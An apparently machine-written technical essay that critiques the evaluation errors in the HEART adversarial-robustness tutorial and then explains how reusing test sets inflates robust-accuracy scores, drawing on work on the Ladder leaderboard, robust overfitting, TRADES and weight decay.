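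The clean score instead comes from predictions that the developer supplies when creating the metric object. The notebook prints a clean score of 7 for total variation, but it computes that score from the JPEG model's predictions and never measures the clean accuracy of total variation.

The attacked score for JPEG is calculated correctly, but it comes from a reused attack. The developers compute PGD on the undefended model, without accounting for the compression. The equal clean and attacked scores are a warning sign, because an attack that doesn't reduce a small image network's accuracy at all at this budget has probably missed adversarial examples that exist.

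The JPEG test also starts from the wrong model. A comment in the code describes the classifier as fresh, but the code copies the adversarially trained model from the previous step. Without compression, that model classified 9 clean images correctly, and 7 under a PGD attack computed on the undefended model. On these counts, adding compression gave no more correct answers under attack and two fewer on clean images.

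HEART's developers then invite the reader to vary the quality setting to try to raise robust accuracy above the previous result. This is tuning on test data, and each new setting is another chance of a lucky score on the same twelve images. Reusing the attack is a separate problem, because a setting can score well by disrupting the old perturbations even if an attacker could easily make new ones. Tuning on validation images would fix only the first problem.

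Total-variation minimisation keeps a random subset of an image's pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible. The defended model gets 8 of the PGD images right, one more than the adversarially trained model it is built on, but that difference could easily come from the random choice of pixels. The developers again compute the attack on the undefended model and encourage readers to adjust the settings on the same images.

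### A black-box attack that often fails

The model with total variation classifies 6 of the HopSkipJump images correctly. HEART's developers compare this with the 8 it gets right under PGD to show that a defence can perform differently against white-box and black-box attacks. But neither attack had access to the defence. PGD's changes to an image are also limited to 0.03, while HopSkipJump has no fixed budget.

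HopSkipJump starts from an image of random noise that the model labels differently from the photograph. It then moves the noise towards the photograph, keeping the label wrong, to find the smallest change that fools the model. With no limit on the change, it should eventually succeed on every image.

The notebook's last black-box test shows that the HopSkipJump attack did not always succeed. The test appears under distillation and is labelled "defended", but the code runs the undefended model. That model gets 6 of the 12 HopSkipJump images right, compared with 9 of the 12 originals. Even if the attack turned all three wrong answers into right ones, at least three of the nine correct answers must have survived, so it failed on at least a third of the images the model originally got right. The score for total variation is also the same as the score with no defence.

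The likely cause is a setting that limits the attack to one random starting image. The default in HEART (2024)'s own version of HopSkipJump is 100. If the network labels both the random image and the photograph "building", the attack has no starting point. In that case, Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump* returns the original photograph. If ART's version does the same, some of the supposedly attacked images are unaltered.

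The distilled model classifies 10 clean images and 5 PGD images correctly. The developers train it on the twelve test images and reuse an attack on the undefended model, repeating both errors found in adversarial training. The code also has the same mismatch between the optimiser and the copied model. The attack uses five steps instead of ten, so the result can't be compared with the undefended model's 4 correct answers. Even if the attacks matched, a difference of one image would be too small to show whether distillation helps.

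### A detector tested on its own training data

The notebook's detector is a separate network that learns to tell clean images from attacked ones. The developers train it for 200 passes on the twelve clean photographs and their twelve PGD versions, then test it on the same 24 images. It flags all twelve PGD images and none of the clean ones.

The detector was trained on its test data, and this time that almost certainly affects the score. It has about 97,000 adjustable weights and was trained on only 24 images, so it could memorise every label without learning anything about adversarial perturbations in general. A Wilson interval for 12 of 12 would run from 76% to 100%, but it would be meaningless here because the training data included the test images and their labels.

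HopSkipJump is a held-out attack for the detector, meaning it played no part in building the defence. The detector flags 3 of the 12 HopSkipJump images, with an interval from 9% to 53%. This suggests that it learned features of PGD images that HopSkipJump images lack. But some attacks may have failed and returned the original photograph, which the detector would be right not to flag. The HopSkipJump images also come from photographs that the detector saw in training, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms or detection on new photographs.

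The developers warn that images a detector flags drop out of the evaluation, and that if it flags every attacked image, the software displays a robust accuracy of 1. A detector that flagged every input, clean or attacked, would get the same score. A detector's robust accuracy is therefore informative only alongside its false alarm rate.

### The certified defence

The last defence avoids the main errors. HEART's developers train it on xView's training split and test it on ten images from the test split. Seven of those ten are among the original twelve, but this does no harm because they didn't train the defence on any of them. They also compute the attack, a visible patch up to 50 pixels wide, against the defended model itself.

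The defence is a form of derandomised smoothing. The model classifies many copies of an image, each showing only a column 50 pixels wide, and takes a majority vote. An image 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes, one for each column position, and a 50-pixel patch can touch at most $50+50-1=99$ of the columns. Each affected vote could move from the winning label to the runner-up, reducing the lead by two. No such patch can change the result if the lead exceeds 198 votes.

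The model labels 9 of the 10 patched images correctly, but with so few images the interval is wide, from 60% to 98%. This is ordinary accuracy under one attack, although the notebook section is about certification. The notebook does not print the share of images with a large enough lead for a guarantee, and that share could be much lower at this patch size. The developers put the same model's accuracy without the defence at 30% but include no code for that comparison.

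### What the notebook is for

The notebook still works as an introduction to the software. It runs in under two minutes, and its stated lessons are qualitative: defences can reduce clean accuracy, their performance depends on the attack, and hardened models remain vulnerable. HEART's developers warn about overfitting and show the recrafted result directly below the more favourable one. They do not present any score as evidence that a model is ready for use.

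The risk is that readers will copy the code for a real evaluation. Another HEART guide, the *DoD Tutorial*, has a similar problem. In it, a fictional test engineer checks a model that finds objects in drone footage, using five images to save computing time. The code takes the model's own confident detections as the correct answers and then scores the model against them. The model gets a perfect 1, which the developers present as confirmation that it works properly. Almost any deterministic model would get a perfect score this way. The score is a reasonable baseline for measuring how much an attack changes the detections, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

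### Changes that would make the comparisons informative

All the comparisons need more test images, kept out of training and tuning. For a model with about 50% robust accuracy, a 95% interval of plus or minus five points takes about 385 images. Each defence also needs its own changes:

- For adversarial training, the developer should copy the model before creating the optimiser, train on the training split, and report the recrafted result. A stronger attack than ten-step PGD is easy to add. By default, the AutoAttack class in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* combines PGD, two versions of Auto-PGD, DeepFool and Square Attack. Its default budget is 0.3, however, so the developer must set it to 0.03 and reduce the default step size of 0.1 as well.
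- For JPEG and total variation, each test should start from the original model and use a new metric object. The developer should choose the settings on validation images and recraft PGD against the defended model, with an approximate gradient for the preprocessing step and, for total variation, an average over random draws.
- For HopSkipJump, the developer should restore the 100 starting attempts and run the attack separately on the undefended and defended models. An image should count as a successful attack only if the change stays within a limit set in advance.
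- For distillation, the final test should use the distilled model in place of the undefended one. Both models should face the same number of PGD steps, as well as a working black-box attack, because distillation can mask gradients.
- For the detector, the developer should train on one set of photographs, choose the alarm threshold on another, and test on a third with both PGD and an unfamiliar attack. The detection rate should count only images that fool the classifier, alongside the false alarm rate on clean images. A further attack should try to fool the classifier and the detector together.
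- For the certified defence, the developer should print the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified for the chosen patch size, next to the accuracy under the patch attack.

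## Theory: how far choosing on the test set can inflate a score

Suppose a developer attacks $k$ candidate defences on the same $n$ test images and keeps the one with the highest score. Candidate $j$'s measured score is its true robust accuracy $R_j$ plus attack error $a_j$ and sampling noise $s_j$:

$$A_j = R_j + a_j + s_j$$

Let $w$ be the winner and $b$ the candidate with the highest true robust accuracy. The winner has the top score, so $A_w \ge A_b$, and rearranging gives

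$$(a_w+s_w)-(a_b+s_b)\;\ge\;R_b-R_w\;\ge\;0$$

The winner's two unwanted terms therefore add up to at least as much as those of the truly best defence. If the developer picks a worse defence, the winner's total exceeds the best defence's by at least the robustness lost. If the defences are equally good, the choice does no damage, but the winner's score can still overstate its robustness on new images.

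### The best of k equally good defences

To isolate the sampling part, assume a perfect attack, so that every $a_j$ is zero, and give all $k$ candidates the same true robust accuracy $p$. Each image counts 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which has variance $p(1-p)$. The average over $n$ independent images has the standard error

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a few hundred images or more, the noise is close to normally distributed. If the candidates' noise terms are also independent, the largest of them stays below $x$ standard errors with probability $\Phi(x)^k$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the largest value, and its mean is

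$$c_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For two candidates the integral equals $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56. Numerical integration gives the other values. The expected inflation is $c_k\sigma$, shown here in percentage points for $p=0.5$:

| Candidates | $c_k$ | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
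| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

The number of images affects the inflation much more than the number of candidates does. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds less than half a percentage point on 10,000 images, while cutting the images from 10,000 to 1,000 more than triples the inflation. The normal approximation is rough for the twelve images in HEART's tutorial, but the binomial distribution is exact. The best of ten independent defences, each with a true accuracy of 50%, would get 8.6 of the twelve right on average, or 72%.

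Inflation is largest when the candidates are about equally good. If the true accuracies of two candidates differ by $d$, the winner's score is inflated by $\tau\varphi(d/\tau)$ on average, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their noise terms. For independent candidates near 50% on 10,000 images, $\tau$ is 0.71 points. The inflation is then 0.28 points if the two are equally good, 0.10 if they are one point apart, and practically zero if they are two points apart, because luck almost never decides the winner at that distance. A developer comparing neighbouring settings of one defence is much closer to the case of equally good candidates.

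A general bound needs neither equal candidates nor independent ones. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_j s_j]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda\max_j s_j}\right]\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda s_j}\right]\;\le\;k\,e^{\lambda^2/8n}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The last is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for an average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms, dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{8n\ln k}$ gives

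$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j s_j\right]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

For 100 candidates, the bound is 1.5 points on 10,000 images and 4.8 on 1,000, compared with 1.3 and 4.0 in the table. It is fairly tight when the candidates are independent and $p$ is near one half. It requires that the developer fixed all the candidates before seeing any test score.

### Candidates that resemble one another

In practice, candidate defences are rarely independent. Two versions of the same network tend to fail on the same images, so a test set that happens to be hard lowers both scores without changing their ranking.

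This is easy to add to the calculation. Let $D$ be the share of images on which one candidate is right and the other wrong. If all pairs of candidates are equally accurate and equally similar, the part of the noise they share cancels in the comparison, and the expected inflation becomes

$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{D}{2n}}$$

Independent candidates with $p=0.5$ disagree on half the images, which gives the earlier figure of 1.3 points of inflation for 100 candidates and 10,000 images. If the candidates disagreed on only 15% of the images, the inflation would be 0.7 points.

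*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 well-known ImageNet classifiers. Averaged over all 2,145 pairs, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, and only one was right on the other 15%. Models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes would have agreed on 62%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on another 4.7%, so nearly a third of the test set had no influence on how the models ranked.

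Mania and colleagues then asked how many models one could test on 50,000 images while keeping every measured accuracy within one percentage point of its true value with 95% probability. They calculated 257,397 models when they ignored similarity between the models, and about four times as many when they accounted for it. Both answers come from exact binomial probabilities. The textbook formula, which puts the chance of any error above $\varepsilon$ at no more than $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ for $k$ models and $n$ images, would allow only about 550 models. A pessimistic result from that formula is therefore weak evidence that reuse has made a test set unreliable.

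Networks from a single search are even more alike. Mania and colleagues ran an automatic architecture search on CIFAR-10 and found that its 20 top-scoring configurations agreed on 97.6% of images. Part of that agreement comes from high accuracy, since networks that are 96.9% accurate would agree on 94% of images even if their errors were unrelated. But these networks disagreed less than half as often as they would have with unrelated errors.

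All of these measurements used clean images. A hardened classifier often fails on about half of attacked images, so two candidates can disagree much more. Adversarial training and a JPEG filter may also be less alike than two standard ImageNet networks. The correction is probably largest for successive checkpoints of one training run, where experiments can measure the inflation directly.

### When each candidate depends on earlier scores

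Developers seldom fix all their candidates in advance. They look at a score, change something and test again, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. The bound of $\sqrt{\ln k/2n}$ then no longer holds, because the second candidate depends on the test images through the first score.

One can repair the argument by counting every candidate that the developer might have reached. A score on $n$ images takes one of $n+1$ values, so $k-1$ scores can come back in at most $(n+1)^{k-1}$ ways. If the developer follows a fixed rule, each way leads to one final candidate. Putting that number in place of $k$ gives

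$$\sqrt{\frac{(k-1)\ln(n+1)}{2n}}$$

For 100 candidates on 10,000 images, the bound rises from 1.5 points to 21 because it now grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log k}$.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that growth of this order can really happen. They studied competitions in which the organiser hides the test labels and publishes a score for every submission, as the competition company Kaggle does. Their attack is on the leaderboard and involves no altered images. For a problem with two labels, the competitor does the following:

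1. Fill in $k$ answer sheets at random, each with one label per test example.
2. Submit them all and read off the scores.
3. Discard every sheet that scored below 50%.
4. For each example, take the majority vote of the remaining sheets, and submit the result.

With 10,000 examples and 1,000 random sheets, each sheet's score has a standard error of half a percentage point. The roughly 500 sheets that survive step 3 are right on 50.4% of the examples on average. This advantage is small, but the majority vote combines it across all the sheets. On a given example, the expected number of correct votes is 252 out of 500, with a standard deviation of 11, so the majority is right about 57% of the time. The final sheet's score is therefore inflated by seven points, since it would score 50% on new examples. Picking the best single sheet of the 1,000 would have inflated the score by only 1.6 points.

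The gain is generally of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

A well-meaning developer can do something similar to submitting random answers by trying many small changes, keeping those that raised the test score and combining them. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, tested this by using brain-scan measurements from 628 people to predict scores on a memory and reasoning test. They first shuffled the scores so that no real relationship remained. They then ranked 300 measurements by how well each did on the public leaderboard and built a joint model from the best ones. As they added more measurements, the model's error fell on the leaderboard and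 rose on the final test data.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell competitors less. Their Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only for a clear improvement. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute its error rate on the hidden labels.
2. Compare this with the best error rate published so far. (Before the first submission, that value is infinite.)
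3. If the new error rate is lower by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best value again.

Suppose the step is one point and five submissions have actual test-set accuracies of 50.0%, 50.6%, 51.3%, 51.9% and 52.4%. The competitor sees 50, 50, 51, 51 and 52. From the second and fourth scores, the competitor learns only that those submissions were not clear improvements, and so cannot use them to accumulate small gains that come from luck.

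The proof uses the same counting as before. An error rate can fall by a full step $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times, and the answers between those falls add no new information. The number of possible answer histories is therefore roughly exponential in $1/\eta$, whereas under full disclosure it is exponential in $k$. Ignoring logarithms, this gives a sampling error of about $\sqrt{1/(\eta n)}$, and the coarseness of the published values adds an error of $\eta$. A smaller step increases the first error and reduces the second. The two balance at $\eta=n^{-1/3}$, and Blum and Hardt's guarantee is of that order, with only a logarithmic dependence on $k$.

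The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not each separate submission. That is enough for choosing a defence, but at 10,000 images $n^{-1/3}$ is 4.6 points, which constants and logarithms make larger, and defences often differ by less than that. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own step size from a paired comparison with the previous best, at a significance level of about 0.15. It did well in their simulation of the majority attack, although the significance test is a heuristic because the submissions depend on the data.

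### Attacks on the Ladder, and noise as a repair

The Ladder still leaks some information whenever it publishes an improvement. Chaibub Neto and colleagues exploited this with an attack that builds a model one measurement at a time. The attacker submits a model for every available measurement and keeps the measurement that caused the last improvement in the published score. The attacker then pairs it with each of the others, looks for the last improvement again, and continues in the same way. In a simulation with 1,000 meaningless measurements and 120 cases, split about equally into training, leaderboard and final sets, ten rounds reduced the leaderboard error to about 0.4, while the expected error on new data was about 1. This setting was very favourable to the attacker, because ten rounds take nearly 10,000 submissions and the leaderboard set had only about 40 cases.

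Their fix, LadderBoot, replaces the exact score with an average over a few random resamples of the test cases. In their simulation, ten resamples left enough noise to hide the jumps, but a hundred did not. An attacker can still average the noise away by submitting the same model repeatedly, so the organiser has to reject duplicates or limit submissions.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found an attack that does not depend on a small sample. The majority attack stalls against the Ladder because random answer sheets soon stop beating the best published score. An attacker who is certain of the labels for a fifth of the examples can get around this. They first answer all of those wrongly and the rest at random, which puts the score near 40%, and then correct a few more of the known examples with each submission. The score keeps rising by enough for the Ladder to publish a new one.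 The attacker can then subtract the contribution of the known examples to learn how well the random answers did on the rest.

Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to the published score. Its error is of order $n^{-0.4}$ up to logarithms. At 10,000 images, again ignoring constants, that is 2.5 points instead of 4.6. Hardt also proved that an algorithm that always publishes a score very close to the actual test-set score cannot have error below about $n^{-1/3}$, so the improvement requires the noise. In simulation, noise about three times as large as the ordinary standard error mostly neutralised the majority attack. For 10,000 images near 50% accuracy, that means adding noise of about 1.5 points to every published score.

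In 2017 the gap between $n^{-0.4}$ and the theoretical limit of $n^{-1/2}$ was still open. These mechanisms let many people query one hidden test set over a long time, but they give less precise results. A single developer evaluating defences can avoid this loss of precision by keeping a separate validation set, if there is enough data.

### Why the worst case is rare

The majority attack describes ordinary work poorly. Blum and Hardt used data from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 examples and the final ranking another 8,400. The 50 leading submissions scored slightly worse on the public leaderboard than in the final ranking, by an amount that chance could explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that a person who uses the test set only to check for a clear improvement over the previous best is in effect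 running the Ladder.

The number of classes also helps. With two labels, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. With ten, it leaves nine possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with $m$ equally likely classes, no strategy can gain more than about

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{nm}},\;\frac{k}{n}\right\}$$

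over random guessing, up to constants and logarithms. As long as $k$ is below about $n/m$, reaching a given bias takes at least about $m$ times as many submissions as with two classes. Their own efficient attack gains only $\sqrt{k/n}/m$, so the protection may be stronger than the bound implies.

This result assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the labels. A developer always has a working model, which narrows the plausible labels for each image. Feldman and colleagues tried to exploit this on ImageNet, using a network that was 75.1% accurate and had the correct label among its top two guesses for 85.3% of the images. After 5,200 submissions, feeding the network's probabilities into the attack gained 0.42 points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident gained 1.44 points. Choosing only between its top two guesses on those images, which makes the problem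 binary again, gained 3.0 points.

The 5,200 submissions carefully designed to inflate the ImageNet score raised it by only three points, which is reassuring for that dataset. CIFAR-10 offers less protection because it has ten classes and a fifth as many test images. When a developer takes the best of $k$ fixed candidates, the inflation depends on accuracy, disagreement, $k$ and $n$, but not on the number of classes.

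### Attack error does not average out

Everything so far applies to robust accuracy because the proofs only require the score to be an average of one number between 0 and 1 per image. For robust accuracy, that number is 1 if the model classifies the image correctly under attack and 0 otherwise. But the proofs compare the score on the test images with the score on all possible images *under the same attack*. If the attack is weak, both scores are too high, and even a leaderboard that prevented all overfitting to the test set would overstate robustness.

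Suppose a developer has ten defences, all with a true robust accuracy of 40%, and tests them with one weak attack. The attack finds every harmful perturbation against the first defence, but gradient masking hides more and more of them in the others. The attack's overestimates of robust accuracy rise in equal steps from 0 to 30 points, so the measured scores run from 40% to 70%. The developer picks the last defence and reports 70%. Larger errors have occurred in practice. A reused attack overstated the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened network by at least 40 points.

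With 10,000 images in each test set, the expected reported scores are:

| Attack used throughout | Same images for choosing and reporting | Fresh images for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40.8% | 40.0% |
| Weak | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Testing on fresh images removes the 0.8 points of selection bias in the first row. It leaves the second row unchanged because the attack misses the same kinds of perturbation on new images. A larger test set does not help there either. Sampling noise in a small test set might sometimes lead the developer to pick another defence, but with many images the developer picks the one with the largest attack error almost every time.

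The weak attack can also lead the developer to choose a less robust defence. Suppose an eleventh defence has a true robust accuracy of 55% and an attack error of 5 points. It scores 60% and loses to a defence whose true robust accuracy is 15 points lower. If the developer then runs a strong attack on the winner alone, the report will correctly give 40%, but the developer has already discarded the better defence. The attack therefore has to be strong both when the developer chooses a defence and when they compute the final score.

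Unlike sampling error, which a developer can halve by collecting four times as many images, attack error has no formula. Without further information, we know only that it cannot exceed the measured score, so a defence that scores 53% may have a true robust accuracy on those images of anything from 0 to 53%. A certificate can narrow this range. If it proves that the defence is robust on 30% of the images, the attack error is at most 23 points. But no theorem gives the reduction in PGD's error from doubling the number of steps, and a score that has stopped falling may only mean that this kind of attack cannot lower it further.

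## Controlled experiments: choosing checkpoints on test data, and training on it

Developers most often compare checkpoints from a single training run. These checkpoints are very similar, so theory predicts that picking the best one on the test images inflates robust accuracy only slightly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tested this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found a difference of 0.2 points. They also found that the choice of checkpoint can change robust accuracy by eight points or more, so a method that stops training early can appear to beat an equally good one that doesn't. Training on the test images is far more serious. In experiments by software-testing researchers, it inflated the robust accuracy of already hardened models by 9 to 39 points.

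### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) against PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. They report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, so lower is better.

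Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, robust error on the test images fell to 43.2%. It then rose for the rest of the run and averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. In ordinary training on clean images, by contrast, test accuracy usually keeps improving slowly, so developers are used to training for as long as they can and keeping the last checkpoint.

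The pattern recurred on other datasets and with FGSM in place of PGD. The errors below are percentages under a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset | Training attack | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | PGD | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 53.7 | 59.8 | 6.1 |
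| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the least precise. Rice and colleagues continued training a published model instead of starting from scratch, and its error fluctuated so much that the standard deviation over the last five epochs was 8.9 points. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment at four perturbation budgets and reports much milder overfitting at 2/255 than at the larger ones.

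Clean accuracy does not reveal robust overfitting. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of 13.9% at its most robust checkpoint and 13.4% at the end of training, so a developer who chose by clean accuracy would pick the later checkpoint and lose about eight points of robustness. Attacking the training images does not reveal the problem either, because the network keeps getting better at resisting those attacks. Running PGD on the training images can expose a different failure, seen in some FGSM-trained networks, which resist only the single-step attack. Robust overfitting shows up only on attacked images that the network has not trained on.

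Rice and colleagues found that none of the remedies they tried on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, beat early stopping on its own. Blanking out a patch of each training image left a final error of 48.8%, and blending pairs of images left 49.1%, compared with 46.9% for early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting. Adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, reduced the lowest error to 40.2%, but the error then varied over a range of almost ten percentage points from epoch to epoch. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters even when a network does not steadily get worse.

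### How early stopping favoured TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, changes the loss used in adversarial training to

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(x+\delta),\,p_\theta(x)\right)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. In the second, $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's class probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much an attack can change them. The setting $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and stability under attack.

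TRADES looked like a large advance over the network of Mądry and colleagues, in a comparison where the two were trained for different numbers of epochs. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 20 steps. The network of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 54.2% under an attack with the same number of steps. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. The TRADES paper describes a run of 100 epochs, but its code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100, the checkpoint just after that first cut had the lowest test error. When they trained TRADES on the longer schedule of Mądry and colleagues, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end of training.

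They then gave plain PGD training the same advantage by keeping the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the test images. With the same architecture and 20-step attack as TRADES, it reached 42.3% robust error, about a point lower than the published TRADES result. Their own slightly stronger PGD attack gave 43.2% for plain training and 45.0% for TRADES.

Early-stopped TRADES has an error rate 8.0 points lower than plain PGD training run to the end (43.4% against 51.4%). The gap shrinks to 0.8 points when both run to the end, and plain PGD training is slightly ahead when both stop at their best checkpoint. Nearly all of the apparent advantage therefore came from comparing an early checkpoint of one method with a late checkpoint of the other.

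Rice and colleagues describe the TRADES result as relying on the best test-set checkpoint. But the released code fixes the number of epochs at 76 in advance, so it doesn't use the test images to decide when to stop. If Zhang and colleagues used test results, they did so when choosing that number, and the code doesn't show how they chose it. This hardly matters for the comparison with plain training, because an epoch chosen on validation images would have given TRADES almost the same advantage over a baseline that never stopped early.

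### How much the test set inflated the choice of checkpoint

To measure the inflation, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and trained a ResNet-18 on the rest. They attacked both the validation and the test images throughout training. The checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the validation images had a robust error of 46.9% on the test images, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images.

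The difference of 0.2 points amounts to about 20 of the 10,000 test images. It combines selection bias with any real difference between the two checkpoints. Write $T$ for the checkpoint chosen on test images and $V$ for the one chosen on validation images, and let $\hat R$ and $R$ be accuracy under this PGD attack on the test images and on new images. Since $V$ was chosen without the test images, $\hat R(V)$ is right on average, and

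$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat R(T)-\hat R(V)\right]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat R(T)-R(T)\right]}_{\text{selection bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[R(T)-R(V)\right]}_{\text{real difference}}$$

The second term is probably positive or close to zero, because ten times as many images guided $T$'s selection. The gap between the two scores should therefore slightly overstate the selection bias on average.

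The estimate comes from a single run, so its exact size is unreliable. But a much larger bias is unlikely, because the validation and test curves stayed close together throughout training and the general bound for choosing among 200 fixed candidates on 10,000 images is 1.6 points. For ten equally good checkpoints that disagree on 5% of the images, the theory predicts a bias of 0.24 points.

The validation set worked even though 1,000 images give a standard error of about 1.6 points, because the checkpoints differed by up to eight points. Neighbouring checkpoints differ by less, but much of the sampling noise cancels when comparing such similar checkpoints.

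The figure of 0.2 points covers only the choice of checkpoint. In another experiment, Rice and colleagues tried 13 learning-rate schedules and recorded the lowest test error for each, so the test images influenced the choice of both schedule and checkpoint. The errors ranged from 46.0% to 51.0%, compared with 46.7% for the standard schedule. Without a validation set, they could not tell how much of the best schedule's 0.7-point improvement was real. They present the experiment as an investigation of overfitting, not as a new record, but a developer who tuned a defence this way would add to the selection bias with each choice.

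The two problems in the TRADES comparison need separate fixes. Choosing the checkpoint on validation images instead of test images removes a bias of about 0.2 points. If a developer does this for the new defence but trains the baseline to the end, the comparison will still be off by about eight points. Giving both methods the same stopping rule removes most of that error, even if the rule uses test images.

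### Weight decay and what remained of the TRADES advantage

Papers differ in their stopping rules and in other training settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 methods. Only two, TRADES and the method of Rice and colleagues, stopped training early. The planned length of training ranged from 30 to 300 epochs. The methods also used three different values of weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small by shrinking them at every update.

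Pang and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet with each value, using plain PGD training and changing nothing else. The results are accuracies, so higher is better:

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Varying weight decay alone changed accuracy by 7.15 points under PGD and 5.76 points under AutoAttack, but changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. A developer who tuned it for clean accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the most robust value. Many papers on new defences claim smaller gains than these, so a new method can appear more robust than the baseline because its developers chose a better weight decay than the baseline's.

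Pang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. They apparently measured that accuracy on the test images, since they describe their weight-decay results as the best test accuracy. A selection bias of a few tenths of a point cannot explain a gap of seven points, especially when the same rule applied to every setting. The choice of attack made a larger difference than the selection did. For the most robust network in the table, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 52.19%, so PGD had overstated robust accuracy by at least 4.4 points.

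Weight decay also complicates the finding that plain PGD training matches TRADES. The TRADES code uses 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain training. They reran TRADES from its public code and mention changing only the learning-rate schedule, so they probably kept its lower weight decay. Pang and colleagues trained both methods with both values on the same architecture. Under AutoAttack, the accuracies were:

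| Weight decay | Plain PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES beats plain training by 2.2 or 1.6 points. But plain training with a weight decay of 0.0005 beats TRADES with 0.0002 by 1.3 points, which resembles the result of Rice and colleagues. Early stopping had exaggerated the advantage of TRADES, and the difference in weight decay then seems to have hidden what remained of it.

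In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) reached a similar answer with a stricter procedure. They chose checkpoints on separate validation images and used the same default settings for both methods. TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 51.91% on the test images, while ten runs of plain adversarial training averaged 50.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The TRADES figure comes from the better of two runs, which raises it slightly, but probably by much less than the 1.1-point gap. TRADES was more robust but had lower clean accuracy, at 82.74% against 84.85%.

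Together, these experiments suggest that TRADES gives a real improvement of one to two points. This is far less than the published comparison implied, but several times larger than the selection bias from choosing a checkpoint on the test images.

### How later researchers choose checkpoints

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 hardened models, so they needed a rule that would work without inspecting each run. For every setting, they did the following:

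1. Train two models, and during training attack 1,024 validation images with 40-step PGD.
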